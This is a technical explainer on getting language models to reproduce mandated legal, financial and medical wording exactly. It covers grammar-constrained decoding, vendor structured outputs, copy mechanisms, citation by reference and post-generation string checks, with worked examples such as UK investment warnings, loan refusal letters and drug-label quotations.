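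The fixed link text in the UK rules, "Take 2 mins to learn more", is short enough to trace in full. Suppose the grammar accepts only those 25 characters. Many tokens include the space before a word, so with a simplified vocabulary the mask changes like this:

| Text so far | Allowed next tokens | A blocked token |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "Take", "Ta", "T" | "Learn" |
| Take | " 2", " " | " two" |
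| Take 2 | " mins", " min", " " | " minutes" |
| Take 2 mins | " to", " " | "," |
| Take 2 mins to | " learn", " " | " find" |
| Take 2 mins to learn | " more", " " | The end token |
| Take 2 mins to learn more | The end token | "." |

Different tokens can produce the same characters. If the vocabulary contains "Take", "Ta", "ke" and the four single letters, there are five ways to spell "Take", and a correct checker allows all of them. Suppose the model gives "Take" a probability of 0.018, and "Ta" and "T" 0.001 each. After masking, these become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the link starts with "Take" whichever token the model picks. The checker must also examine every character in a token and block one such as " more!", which begins correctly but then adds a character that the grammar forbids.

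### When the grammar allows only one string

In this example the correct link has a probability of 1, even if the model gave "Take" a probability of one in a million. The model contributes nothing to the wording, so code could paste in the same 25 characters. Forcing the 104-word US statement on hypothetical results also takes about 130 generation steps to reproduce text the firm already has in its database, unless the software skips steps with only one possible outcome.

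Forcing can fail where insertion would work. The formula needs at least one allowed token with a probability above zero, an assumption that *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. If the software applies a sampling limit such as top_k before the mask, it may discard the only correct token and have nothing left to pick.

### Choosing among texts, filling slots and joining passages

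A grammar can allow several approved texts and let the model choose between them. The checker usually stores them in a prefix tree, which *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a way to check whether a string belongs to a set. Texts that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. For example, the UK warnings for unlisted shares and peer-to-peer loans first differ after "prepared to lose", where one continues with "all" and the other with "money".

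Every warning in the tree is correctly worded, but the model can easily pick the wrong one. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 to "all", which leads to the share warning, and 0.1 to "money", which leads to the loan warning. It then gives the rest of the share warning a probability of 0.1 and the rest of the loan warning 0.9. The mask takes only the next token into account, so the software picks the share warning with a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 75%. But the model's probabilities for the complete texts are 0.03 for the share warning and 0.09 for the loan warning, which makes the loan warning three times as likely.

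*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as the model's own distribution over complete valid outputs, and notes that this is generally impractical to compute. With only four warnings, software can compute it by scoring each one in full. But the likelihood of a sentence is poor evidence of which product the customer is asking about. It is better to have the model choose between short labels explained in the prompt, such as SHARES and LOANS, and have code fetch the matching warning.

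A grammar can also fix the wording of a sentence except for a slot that accepts only certain contents, such as a date or a whole number from 0 to 999. Nguyen and colleagues call such limits validity constraints. In their tests on puzzles and mathematics problems, these constraints raised accuracy by up to 17.4% because they ruled out answers of the wrong type or length. But they don't ensure that a number is correct. If a fund's annual return was 12%, the slot would still accept 21%, so code should fill the slot wherever the figure is in a database.

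*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) extends this to texts with several fixed passages separated by gaps. The model adds words only in the gaps, and after each addition the software checks that the full text can still become valid. The method also works for diffusion models, which can fill in a text in any order instead of from left to right. It guaranteed valid results except when sampling timed out, and on average took less than twice as long as unconstrained generation.

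Free text can also come before forced text. In the setup that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the model writes freely until it produces the end token or reaches 600 tokens, and then the grammar takes effect. A futures adviser could let the model explain a simulated result and then force the 130-token statement, for a reply of at most 730 tokens. However, ordinary code can append the statement at the same point, so the grammar helps only if the model still has to choose part of what follows the free text.

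### Why "must contain the warning" is a weak rule

A developer might write a looser rule that allows any reply containing the warning. This is close to how a lawyer would state the requirement, but the mask would block almost nothing under it.

*ChopChop* (2025) defines an unfinished text as completable if some continuation would satisfy the rule. Under a "must contain" rule, every unfinished text is completable, since the whole warning could always come next. The checker therefore blocks only the end token, and only until the warning has appeared.

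This holds even in the middle of the warning. The checker counts how many characters of the warning the latest text matches. If the brewery chatbot writes "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose some", the count falls back to zero and the model continues writing, perhaps with the softened clause about protection. If the end token is then the most likely next token, the mask blocks it and the software picks something else, perhaps a line break or another paragraph about beer. The reply may end up including both the softened warning and the correct one, or it may reach its length limit without the correct one.

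OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documents a failure of this kind in the company's older JSON mode, which requires only that the output be valid JSON. If the developer forgets to ask for JSON in the prompt, the model may produce white space until it reaches the token limit. The mask doesn't stop it because JSON allows any amount of white space between its parts.

The simplest solution is to set the warning's position in advance. If the grammar requires the reply to begin with the warning, the mask forces it from the first token and leaves the rest of the reply free. If the warning has to come later, the grammar can limit the free text before it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and a warning of 130, the free text can have at most 870. After that, the mask allows only tokens that continue the warning. It also has to block ways of splitting the warning into more tokens, because a model that wrote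 it letter by letter would need several hundred.

A bound guarantees that the statement fits, but the switch may come halfway through a sentence. The customer might read "The strategy gained most in", followed by 104 words of legal text. To avoid this, the developer can ask the model for a short explanation and set the bound well above the explanation's usual length.

Researchers in machine translation worked on the same problem before today's chatbots. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (2022) describes lexically constrained decoding, which forces chosen words or phrases into a translation. It builds on beam search, in which the software extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the best. It also records how many of the required phrases each candidate contains, and outputs the best candidate that contains them all. This helps candidates that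 start a required phrase early, since they don't have to outscore every candidate that hasn't started it. But the user must still know in advance which phrases the text needs, so the method doesn't help choose the warning.

### Errors in the software

The guarantee depends on a correct checker, which is hard to write. A grammar usually works with units called terminals, such as a number, a bracket or the word "true", but a model's tokens don't match these units. One token may hold only "tru", and another may hold two closing brackets. Testing every token from scratch at each step would be too slow, so engineers prepare tables in advance and sometimes make mistakes in them.

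In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) compared their own engine, GreatGramma, with three existing ones. They used simplified grammars of the programming languages Go, Java and Python, and three vocabularies of 32,000 to about 152,000 tokens.

| Engine | Result | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | No errors reported | 3 to 15 seconds |
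| SynCode | Blocked valid tokens in Go | 47 to 71 milliseconds |
| XGrammar | Failed on all three grammars | Not measured |
| GreatGramma | No errors reported | 5 to 32 milliseconds |

XGrammar could not process the Java grammar, and it crashed or entered an endless loop on the other two. At Outlines' speed, a 130-token statement would take at least seven minutes. But these grammars had hundreds of rules, and a legally required sentence needs very few, so the results don't mean the engines would fail on a warning. The results are also almost two years old, and the engines may have improved since then. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports overall speeds close to those of unconstrained generation, after some preparation for each grammar.

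For mandated text, wrongly allowing a token can do more harm than wrongly blocking one. If a checker allows an invalid token, the customer may receive altered wording with no sign that anything went wrong. If it blocks a valid token, the model may have to spell the same word with different tokens, or the software may stop with an error that the deployer can see.

*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) addresses both kinds of error. The researchers wrote GreatGramma's checker in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. They proved that the checker allows a token exactly when some continuation leads to an acceptable output, and allows the end token exactly when the text is complete. They believe this is the first computer-checked proof for an entire algorithm of this kind.

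Their work on the proof exposed a bug in the published design, which Park had helped to write. The design could allow the end token in the middle of an unfinished terminal. In the paper's example, a pattern should accept "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, but the faulty version also accepted "ab". A list of refusal reasons separated by semicolons has the same structure, so if a developer defined it as a single terminal, the bug could let a letter end with "length of residence;" and omit the next reason. The bug would not have affected a single fixed sentence, because it occurs only when the pattern returns to its starting point.

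The corrected checker requires, among other conditions, that every single character also be a token and that the grammar contain no dead ends. The proof also requires a separator, a white-space character that the grammar ignores between terminals and that may not occur inside any other terminal. This condition has the largest effect on a legal sentence.

If the separator is a space, no terminal can contain a space, so the developer has to define each word of the sentence as a separate terminal. The grammar then fixes the words and their order but not the spacing. It would accept "Take2mins", or "Take 2 mins" with five spaces after "Take", so the proof would hold even though the text was wrong.

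If the separator is the line break, as in Bhat and colleagues' JSON example, the whole sentence can be one terminal with its spaces fixed. The model could add line breaks before or after it, which rarely matters on a screen. But a notice of several paragraphs needs a terminal for each, and because the grammar ignores line breaks, the model could run two paragraphs together. The checker also always allows another line break between terminals, so a reply could in principle fill up with them and never finish. The proof that the checker makes the right decision at each step doesn't show that the model will ever stop.

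### Effects on the surrounding text

Forcing can also affect the text the model writes around the forced words. If the mask forces an opening that the model gave a very low probability, the model has to continue from text it would rarely have written on its own.

Reddy and colleagues measure this distortion as log(1/α) at each step, and these values add up over the reply. With natural logarithms, a step where the allowed tokens have half the probability adds 0.7, while a step where they have 1% adds 4.6. In a toy example that required a JSON answer, the allowed tokens had almost no probability at the start, because the model would normally have begun with words like "The answer is" instead of a bracket.

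Their remedy is to let the model answer freely, then have it or a smaller model write the final version under the grammar, with the draft in its prompt. The draft makes the required tokens more likely, so the mask has less to change. On school mathematics problems, where an answer had to be both correct and in the required format, drafting first raised the score of a model with 1 billion weights from 15.2% to 39.0%, and that of a model with 14 billion from 86.4% to 95.2%. The larger model's 86.4% with masking but no draft was lower than the 91.1% it scored with instructions alone.

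Other researchers attribute most of the harm to the prompt. In *The Format Tax* (2026), models scored 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced that format. The request lowered scores by 4.2 points and the mask by only 1.6 more, while the share of outputs in the right format rose from 55.7% to 92.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the chance of the right answer, provided that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the grammar accepts the right answer. Masking divides the answer's original probability by α at each step, and α is never greater than 1. Their tests on open models were consistent with this. For example, one small model's score on a word puzzle rose from 60.7% to 66.1%.

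These results are compatible because the proof assumes the reasoning stays the same, while a model that has to reason inside a rigid format may reason differently. Part of the gain that Reddy and colleagues report probably comes from letting the model reason freely first, which Nguyen and colleagues also recommend. An adviser's chatbot should therefore give its explanation before any forced text, or in a separate request.

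Tuccio and colleagues instead change the model through reinforcement learning, in which it produces several outputs, all obeying the grammar, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. One score measures how likely an output is given the input. Another measures how well the original model could reconstruct the input from the output, which penalises vague answers. Across three tasks and models of up to 8 billion weights, this training improved results by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary masking. None of the tasks involved legal text, and a deployer needs access to the model's weights to use this method.

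### What commercial interfaces guarantee

Most deployers rent a model and use the vendor's version of constrained decoding, usually called "structured outputs". The developer supplies a schema, which describes the JSON fields and their permitted values. The schema can limit a field to a list of values (an enum) or a single value (a const). Putting the full legal warning in a const looks like an easy way to force the model to reproduce it.

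Putting the required text in a schema doesn't guarantee exact reproduction with Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* warns that enum and const values may come back with different capitalization, typically at the start of a word after a space. In its example, "Conversation topic 3" in the schema becomes "Conversation Topic 3" in the output. The request finishes normally, with no error. A legally required warning could therefore contain "This Is a high-risk investment". Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare values, which is sensible for a label but would hide the change in a legal text. If the schema contains only a label and code looks up the master text, the changed capitals do no harm.

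The output can also break the schema. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema, but the response still carries a success code. If the output reaches its token limit, it may stop partway through a field. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* adds that a response can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle, and tells developers to treat that response as cut off. OpenAI also describes refusals and token limits as exceptions, and its sample code checks whether a content filter interrupted the output. A reasoning model can use up its token limit before it produces any visible text.

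Every response from Anthropic includes a field with the reason the model stopped. The deployer's code should read that field before showing anything, and release a structured reply only if the model finished normally.

Vendors also support different parts of the schema language. OpenAI lets a developer set the maximum number of items in a list, but Anthropic rejects this limit. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enum values in a schema and 120,000 characters for all names and fixed values together, which is ample for a set of legal notices. With both vendors, the first request with a new schema generally takes longer. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

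### A loan-refusal letter

Suppose a US lender has one approved version of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act notice and a list of 20 approved reasons for refusing a loan. If an automated system made the decision, it can record the reasons as codes, and ordinary software can produce the whole refusal letter without a language model.

A model is more useful when a loan officer decided and left a note, such as "only six months in the job, and we couldn't confirm her salary". The lender needs to match this to its list. The letter then comes together from four sources:

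| Part of the letter | Source |
|---|---|
| Applicant's name, date and decision | Lending system |
| Reasons | Model proposes codes, officer confirms them, code inserts the wording |
| Notice about the Act | Code |
| Name and address of the federal agency | Code |

The schema gives the model four fields for reasons. Each accepts a two-digit code from 01 to 20, and the last three can also be empty. Separate fields limit the number of reasons to four even with Anthropic, which doesn't support a maximum list length. Using digits also avoids the casing problem. For this note, the model might return 07 and 10, which stand for "length of employment" and "unable to verify income".

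Without the mask, a model might write "unstable work history", which is not on the list and may not be what the officer meant. With it, the model can't produce a reason outside the list, but it can still pick the wrong one. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values to fit the schema when the input has nothing to do with it. If the note reads "didn't like the business plan" and none of the 20 reasons fits, the model can only choose a false one. The first field therefore needs an extra code, 99, for "none of these", which sends the case back to the officer. The lender may then have to add a reason to its list.

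The schema also can't stop the model from giving the same code twice, so the software removes duplicates. The officer has to check the rest. Suppose the model picks a wrong code for 2% of 50,000 notes and officers catch 90% of those errors. Then 100 applicants receive a correctly formatted letter with a false reason, in breach of Regulation B.

The lender might want a friendlier letter and add a field in which the model writes an opening paragraph. The model could write anything in that field, including "at your age, a shorter loan would be better", which suggests a reason the officer never gave and the Act may forbid. The lender can avoid this by using a stored opening sentence instead.

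If the model refuses the request or its output is cut short, the software shouldn't build a letter from the fields that arrived. A response that stops after the first code would look like a denied application with only one reason. The officer can pick the reasons from a menu instead. The lender should have that menu ready, because the 30-day deadline for notifying the applicant still applies.

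## Copying the text from a retrieved source

A lender can give a model a list of 20 approved refusal reasons, but a drug's approved label may contain hundreds of sentences, and the one a patient needs depends on the question. Developers usually handle such documents with retrieval, where software searches them for relevant passages and adds those to the prompt. The right passage then has to reach the patient unchanged.

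A system can copy retrieved text in two ways. A copy mechanism raises the probability that the model outputs words already in the input, which makes errors rarer but doesn't rule them out. In copying by reference, the model identifies a passage and code fetches its text, so the model can't change the wording.

### Early copy mechanisms

*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) describes a network whose output is a list of positions in its input. One task was to find the outermost points in a set, the ones a rubber band stretched around the set would touch. The network could choose only points in the set, but it could still choose the wrong ones. After training on sets of 5 to 50 points, it got the outline exactly right for 69.6% of 50-point sets but only 1.3% of 500-point sets. Even the 500-point outlines covered 99.2% of the correct area, so measuring accuracy by area would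 have hidden nearly all the errors.

A pointer network can't write a word that is missing from its input. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) introduced CopyNet, a network that combines pointing with ordinary generation. CopyNet scores the words in its vocabulary and the words in the input, then normalizes all the scores in a single softmax. If a word occurs several times in the input, CopyNet adds its copy probabilities together. It also keeps track of where it found the last word it copied, which helps it copy the word that follows.

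The researchers tested CopyNet on artificial rules that required it to keep some runs of up to 15 random symbols and drop others, and they accepted only exact outputs. When it had to keep one run, CopyNet was right 93.7% of the time, against 69.4% for a similar network without the copy mechanism. With two runs, the figures were 77.5% and 2.6%. The mechanism greatly improved accuracy, but CopyNet still got more than a fifth of the two-run cases wrong.

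*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used a pointer-generator network to write news summaries, copying some words from the article and generating others, partly because earlier models often got factual details wrong. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) found that the network's summaries could be grammatical but false, and traced this to its attention moving to the wrong part of the article. If the input contained several regulatory warnings, a similar jump could produce a text that starts as the warning for shares and ends as the one for cryptoassets.

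### Copy-Paste Language Models

Copy mechanisms fell out of favour when transformers became dominant, because a transformer can already access any earlier token. Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that the remaining obstacle is in the output layer. This layer has to turn the hidden state, a fairly short list of numbers, into scores for a far larger vocabulary, and during training it loses most of the signal the rest of the network should learn from.

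They add a copy head beside this vocabulary head. The copy head compares the current hidden state with those at earlier positions and spreads its probability over the positions. A token's copy probability is the sum over all the places where it occurs. The model then mixes the two heads:

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_vocab(v) + λ · p_copy(v), where λ = c(1 − s)

The gate c is the probability that the vocabulary head assigns to a special copy token, which never appears in the output. The fallback s is the probability that the copy head assigns to the sink, an extra option meaning that nothing in the context is worth copying. If c is 0.96 and s is 0.01, the copy head's weight λ is 0.95. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model when to copy.

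Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. The largest ones reached the final training quality of the standard versions 1.25 to 2 times faster, with about 3% more computation. After instruction tuning, they scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average in tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions. The gain was greatest in models whose normal layers have access to only the last 256 tokens. The copy head raised such a model's success rate from 14.3% to 99.4% when the researchers hid a seven-digit number in filler text of up to 64,000 tokens.

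Models with full attention also became much better at predicting the second half of a random sequence when it repeats the first half. But the main tests didn't measure how often a model reproduces a long passage without a single error. A deployer can't add the copy head to a rented model, and most of the benefit comes from training the model with it.

### Why a higher probability is no guarantee

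Suppose the copy head has 95% of the weight and gives the right token a probability of 0.999 at every step, while the vocabulary head has the other 5% and gives it 0.90. Sampling then picks the right token with probability 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.994, and most of the errors come from the vocabulary head. A 130-token text such as the US statement on hypothetical trading results comes out exactly right with probability 0.994¹³⁰, or about 46%.

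Greedy decoding, by contrast, always picks the most likely token. In the example, the right token is far more likely than any other at every step, so greedy decoding copies the statement correctly every time.

The figure of 0.999 might instead be an average, where the copy head gives the right token a probability near 1 at most steps but points to the wrong place at one step in a thousand. At that step, its 95% weight overrides the vocabulary head, and greedy decoding picks the wrong token. If such steps occur at random, about 88% of the statements are reproduced word for word.

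Retrieval can make copying less reliable by supplying several versions of a text. Suppose the prompt contains the current US statement and two copies of the version it replaced. Where the current text has "these", the old one has "those". The copy head gives a probability of 0.4 to the word's position in the current text and 0.3 to its position in each old copy. The position in the current text is the most likely, but the probabilities for "those" add up to 0.6, so greedy decoding selects the outdated word.

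### CoCoLex and legal answers

A developer who runs an open model can add copying without retraining it. T.Y.S.S, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, do this for legal text. Their software stores the hidden state of each token in the retrieved passages together with the token that follows it. At each step, it finds the stored states closest to the current one and gives probability to the tokens that came next. It then mixes these probabilities with the model's own:

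p(v) = m · p_model(v) + (1 − m) · p_copy(v), where m = exp(−H / ln V)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. H is the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty. It is 0 when the model is certain and ln V when every token is equally likely. The model's share m therefore lies between 0.37 and 1, and copying has the least influence when the model is most confident.

In the brewery chatbot's softened clause, suppose the model gives "are" and "may" a probability of 0.5 each after "and you", from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Then m is about 0.935, and copying supplies the other 0.065. If all of that goes to "are", the correct word, its probability rises to 0.53. Greedy decoding now picks "are", but sampling still picks "may" in 47% of replies. If the model had started with 0.6 for "may", "may" would still lead by 0.56 to 0.44. CoCoLex also averages m over recent steps, which this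 calculation doesn't include.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues tested the method on five collections of legal questions and writing tasks. With the open model Mistral-7B, the scores out of 100 were:

| Material | ROUGE-L, ordinary decoding → CoCoLex | Support from the source, ordinary decoding → CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 54.3 → 55.8 | 76.3 → 81.0 |
| Australian law | 40.5 → 48.3 | 59.9 → 60.9 |
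| Abu Dhabi financial rules | 33.9 → 45.1 | 90.8 → 96.0 |
| European human rights judgments | 21.8 → 29.8 | 89.7 → 92.3 |
| US federal cases | 10.4 → 12.9 | 74.0 → 79.5 |

ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer, and the other score comes from a program that checks whether the source supports the answer. A legal expert also rated 25 answers per method for faithfulness, giving CoCoLex 4.44 out of 5 and ordinary decoding 4.24. CoCoLex took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long per token.

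None of these measures counts exact copies. Low overlap doesn't mean that copying failed, because many of the tasks called for a new explanation. The rise in support from the source, from 90.8 to 96.0, doesn't measure how often a system would reproduce a required sentence word for word.

### Training a model to copy more

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, wanted to reduce hallucinations, meaning claims that the supplied text doesn't support. Across six models' answers to 839 questions, they found that models that copied more from the text made fewer such claims. They then used prompts to produce answers with a lot of copying and trained models to prefer these to ordinary answers. The resulting model, CopyPasteLLM, needed only 365 training examples.

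One test supplied passages that contradicted well-known facts and counted an answer as correct if it followed the passage. CopyPasteLLM, built on Llama-3-8B, scored 92.8%, while the best rival method on the same model scored 80.2%. This is useful for mandated text because a model that relies on the supplied passage is less likely to replace the current wording with an older version from its training data.

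The researchers measured copying by coverage, the share of an answer's tokens that belong to fragments found in the source. CopyPasteLLM's median coverage was 84.4%, compared with 98.9% for CoCoLex. But only 17.9% of CoCoLex's answers to the contradictory passages contained the expected answer, compared with 37.2% of CopyPasteLLM's. Long and colleagues call this "blind copying".

A copy can have 100% coverage without being exact. If a model drops "unlikely" from the UK share warning, the customer reads "you are to be protected if something goes wrong". This reverses the meaning, but coverage is still 100% because every remaining word belongs to a copied fragment. Copy density, a related measure that gives more weight to long fragments, would fall from 28 to 16.6, which is still above CopyPasteLLM's median of 10.5.

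In CP-Order, one of the prompting methods, the model writes out relevant sentences from the source and then orders them by number. Software checks the sentences against the source but accepts 95% similarity. If similarity were measured by word count, a 20-word sentence with one changed word would pass. Numbering the sentences in the source and asking the model only for the numbers would remove this risk.

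### Copying by reference

*Sequential Copying Networks* (2018) describes a network that decides whether to copy, where to start and where to end, and then copies everything in between. If each decision is right 99.4% of the time, the network copies a 130-token statement correctly about 98% of the time, because it makes three decisions instead of 130.

A modern system can get the same benefit without a special network. Software splits the source into numbered passages, the model answers with a number, and code looks up the passage. The code rejects any number that doesn't exist. If the model gives the number of the wrong passage, the customer gets that passage with its wording intact.

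Having the model refer to passages by number is safer than having it calculate character positions, because language models count poorly. If a quotation of the warning "Do not take with alcohol" starts seven characters late, the patient reads "take with alcohol".

Simon Willison's weblog describes one such design, Matt Yeung's Deterministic Quoting. The design puts direct quotations beside the model's answer and guarantees that they come from the source documents unaltered by the model. The guarantee does not cover the answer itself. Willison notes that building such a system takes sophisticated prompts and complex code.

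Anthropic sells a ready-made version. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the model writes each citation in a standard format, and the company's software converts it into the quoted text and its location. The developer can supply the source in three forms:

| Source | Smallest passage | Location returned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Sentence | Character range |
| PDF with readable text | Sentence | Page range |
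| Custom content | A block that the developer defines | Block range |

Custom blocks suit legally required text best because the developer can put a whole notice in one block, so the model can't cite only part of it. With plain text, the developer's code can use the character range to fetch the words from its own stored copy, but a page range is too coarse for this.

In an earlier version of its page, Anthropic guarantees that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". In its guide to the feature, Anthropic also says that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations the developer didn't supply. Neither promise means that the cited passage answers the question. On relevance, Anthropic reports only that in its evaluations the feature was much more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotes.

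Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that a reply will contain a citation. Prompts that ask for only JSON may produce few citations or none, so the developer's code has to check for them.

The software returns the model's own words and the quoted text in separate fields. In Anthropic's example, the model answers "green" and the quotation is "The grass is green." A deployer who needs exact wording has to display the quotation, because the model's sentence is generated text even when its footnote cites a genuine source.

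Legal publishers already use the feature. Anthropic's launch announcement quotes Thomson Reuters, whose CoCounsel assistant serves legal and tax professionals. The publisher had its own citation system but found it hard to build and maintain.

### Errors that remain when the copy is exact

T.Y.S.S and colleagues gave their systems the right documents in advance. They warn that in real use a model may still mislead people if the search misses critical legal information or ranks it too low. Code that copies the retrieved words perfectly will deliver these errors perfectly too:

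- **Wrong document.** A drug may have separate labels for its tablets and its injection, with similar wording and different doses. The system should identify the product before it searches.
- **Superseded version.** An old text can match a question as well as the current one does, and the outdated US trading statement is still online. The search should cover only documents that the deployer has marked as in force.
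- **Passage cut at a boundary.** Software that splits text into sentences may mistake the full stop in an abbreviation for the end of a sentence. Fixed-length passages can end anywhere, even just before "unless".
- **Scanning errors.** If software reads a scanned page and loses a decimal point, 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg. Anthropic's feature can't cite scans without readable text, but a PDF may contain text that a scanner read wrongly years ago. Someone has to compare the stored text with the official document.
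- **Missing qualifier.** The exception to a rule may be in the next sentence, a footnote or another section. A quotation can then be accurate and complete as a sentence but false for the person reading it.

T.Y.S.S and colleagues tried to reduce the damage from badly cut passages by letting the model copy from the whole document, not just the retrieved parts. This improved correctness in both collections tested, but each token took up to three times as long to generate as with ordinary decoding. For copying by reference, it is simpler to divide the source properly beforehand.

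### A patient's question about a drug

Suppose a company sells a blood-pressure tablet, and a patient asks the assistant on its website, "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Suppose also that the tablet's approved label has two relevant sentences: "Most patients may use NSAIDs occasionally. Patients with kidney disease must not use them." NSAIDs are the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen.

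Before launch, the company's reviewers divide the label into 300 blocks, each with a complete instruction and its exceptions. The two sentences about NSAIDs form block 112. The reviewers also record the label's version and link each block to any warning that has to accompany it. The assistant then answers in four steps:

1. Software searches the current label and finds ten blocks that may be relevant. The label doesn't contain the word "ibuprofen", so a search that only matches words, like the one in the CoCoLex tests, could miss block 112. The company therefore stores common drug names as search terms beside the block, without changing the label's text.
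2. The model reads the question and the ten blocks, and returns either a block number or "none". Here it returns 112.
3. Code confirms that 112 was one of the ten and that the label is still in force. It then fetches the block and any linked warnings.
4. The page shows the passage as a quotation, with the name of the drug and the date of the label. A stored sentence below it tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist about their own case.

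If the company had let software split the label into sentences, the model might have selected only the first one. A patient with kidney disease would then have read a sentence that was quoted exactly from an approved document but appeared to permit a dangerous combination.

The model shouldn't add "so ibuprofen is fine for you", because it doesn't know whether the patient has kidney disease. If the model returns "none", the assistant should show a stored reply that refers the patient to a pharmacist.

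The label can also be hard for patients to understand because it is written for doctors. Some drugs have an FDA-approved leaflet for patients, which is usually the better source to quote. For other drugs, the reviewers can write a plain explanation of each block, and code can show it below the quotation. This takes more work at the start, but the company can check 300 explanations before any patient sees them.

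Suppose the search finds the right block for 97% of questions, and the model picks it in 98% of those cases. About 95% of patients then see the right passage. The other 5% see a wrong passage or the stored reply, though no patient sees a reworded passage. The company should therefore test the system with real questions and have a pharmacist judge whether each passage answers the question.

### When to quote and when to use a fixed notice

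Copying by reference works better than a fixed notice when the source is long, the relevant part depends on the question and the exact wording matters. The patient would struggle to find the two sentences they need in a notice containing all 300 blocks, while a short general warning might not mention painkillers. Writing a separate rule for every possible question would be impractical.

If the law requires the same text in every relevant reply, retrieval only adds a chance of choosing the wrong passage. The brewery's warning and the futures adviser's statement belong in the store of master texts, where code can insert them directly. The drug company can use both methods in one reply, with the model choosing the label passage and code adding the 19-word statement about reporting side effects.

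## Checking the text after generation

Every method described so far can still deliver the wrong text. A model can soften a clause, a vendor's software can change capitalization, and a rephrasing component can rewrite a notice that code inserted correctly. A check after generation can catch these errors before the customer sees them, and if the notice has fixed wording, ordinary code can run the check in a fraction of a second.

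### The procedure

1. **Fetch the master text.** Code looks up the version in force for this product and channel and fills in any blank, such as the customer's name. The text has to come from the store. If it came from the prompt, the check would compare an outdated prompt with a copy of itself.
2. **Normalise both texts.** Code converts harmless variants, such as two kinds of apostrophe, to a single form.
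3. **Compare.** Code searches the reply for the master text, character by character.
4. **Count the copies.** The reply should contain one exact copy and no near-copies. A check that looked only for the correct warning would pass a reply that also contained a softened one. Code can find near-copies by looking for other passages that share most of the master text's words.
5. **Check the position.** The US statement on hypothetical results, for example, has to be right beside the results.
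6. **Release, retry or replace.** If the reply passes, the customer sees it. If it fails, the system asks the model for another draft or inserts the master text itself.

### Characters that look alike

A computer stores each character as a number, and characters that look alike can have different numbers. The UK warning for unlisted shares contains two such characters, the apostrophe in "Don't" and the hyphen in "high-risk". The FCA's rulebook uses a curly apostrophe, but most keyboards type a straight one, and a model may write either.

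The hyphen in "high-risk" varies even within the FCA's own documents. FCA's *Strengthening our financial promotion rules for high-risk investments* (2022), which introduced the warning, prints it in the main text with a non-breaking hyphen, which keeps "high" and "risk" on the same line. A diagram on the next page uses an ordinary hyphen and writes "2 mins" as "2mins". A help page from AxiaFunder, an investment platform, puts a space on each side of the hyphen ("high - risk").

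Without normalisation, the check would reject a correct warning because of its apostrophe. With too much, it would miss real changes:

| Change made before comparing | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treat curly and straight apostrophes as the same | Yes | The word stays the same |
| Treat non-breaking and ordinary hyphens as the same | Yes | Only the line break can differ |
| Reduce several spaces or line breaks to one space | Usually | Paragraphs that run together would pass |
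| Ignore capital letters | No | "This Is a high-risk investment" would pass |
| Delete all spaces | No | "Not able" and "notable" would match |
| Delete punctuation | No | "2.5 mg" and "25 mg" would match |

The Unicode Consortium, which assigns each character its number, defines standard forms of normalisation. One, NFC, mainly deals with accents. A computer can store "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent, and NFC makes the two match. This matters for the UK's personalised warning because the customer's name may contain an accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* recommends that any comparison affecting users work as if the text were in NFC.

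A broader form, NFKC, also removes formatting differences, including superscripts. It turns "10⁹" into "109", so a medical text that gave a blood count of 109 instead of a billion would pass the check. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns developers not to apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text.

Neither form solves the problem with the UK warning. NFC leaves both kinds of apostrophe and hyphen unchanged. NFKC changes the non-breaking hyphen, but into a third kind that doesn't match the one on a keyboard. The deployer therefore needs its own short list of acceptable substitutions in addition to NFC.

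Once a passage passes the check, code can replace it with the stored master text, so the customer sees the approved apostrophes and hyphens even if the model wrote different ones.

### Trying again until a draft passes

A system that discards failed drafts and asks for new ones is using rejection sampling. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, describe the result with a formula:

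g(y) = a(y) · b(y) / Z

Here a(y) is the probability that the model writes reply y, and b(y) is 1 if the reply passes the check and 0 if it fails. Z, the acceptance rate, is the total probability of all replies that pass. Failed replies get a probability of zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. On average, the system needs to generate 1/Z replies to get one that passes.

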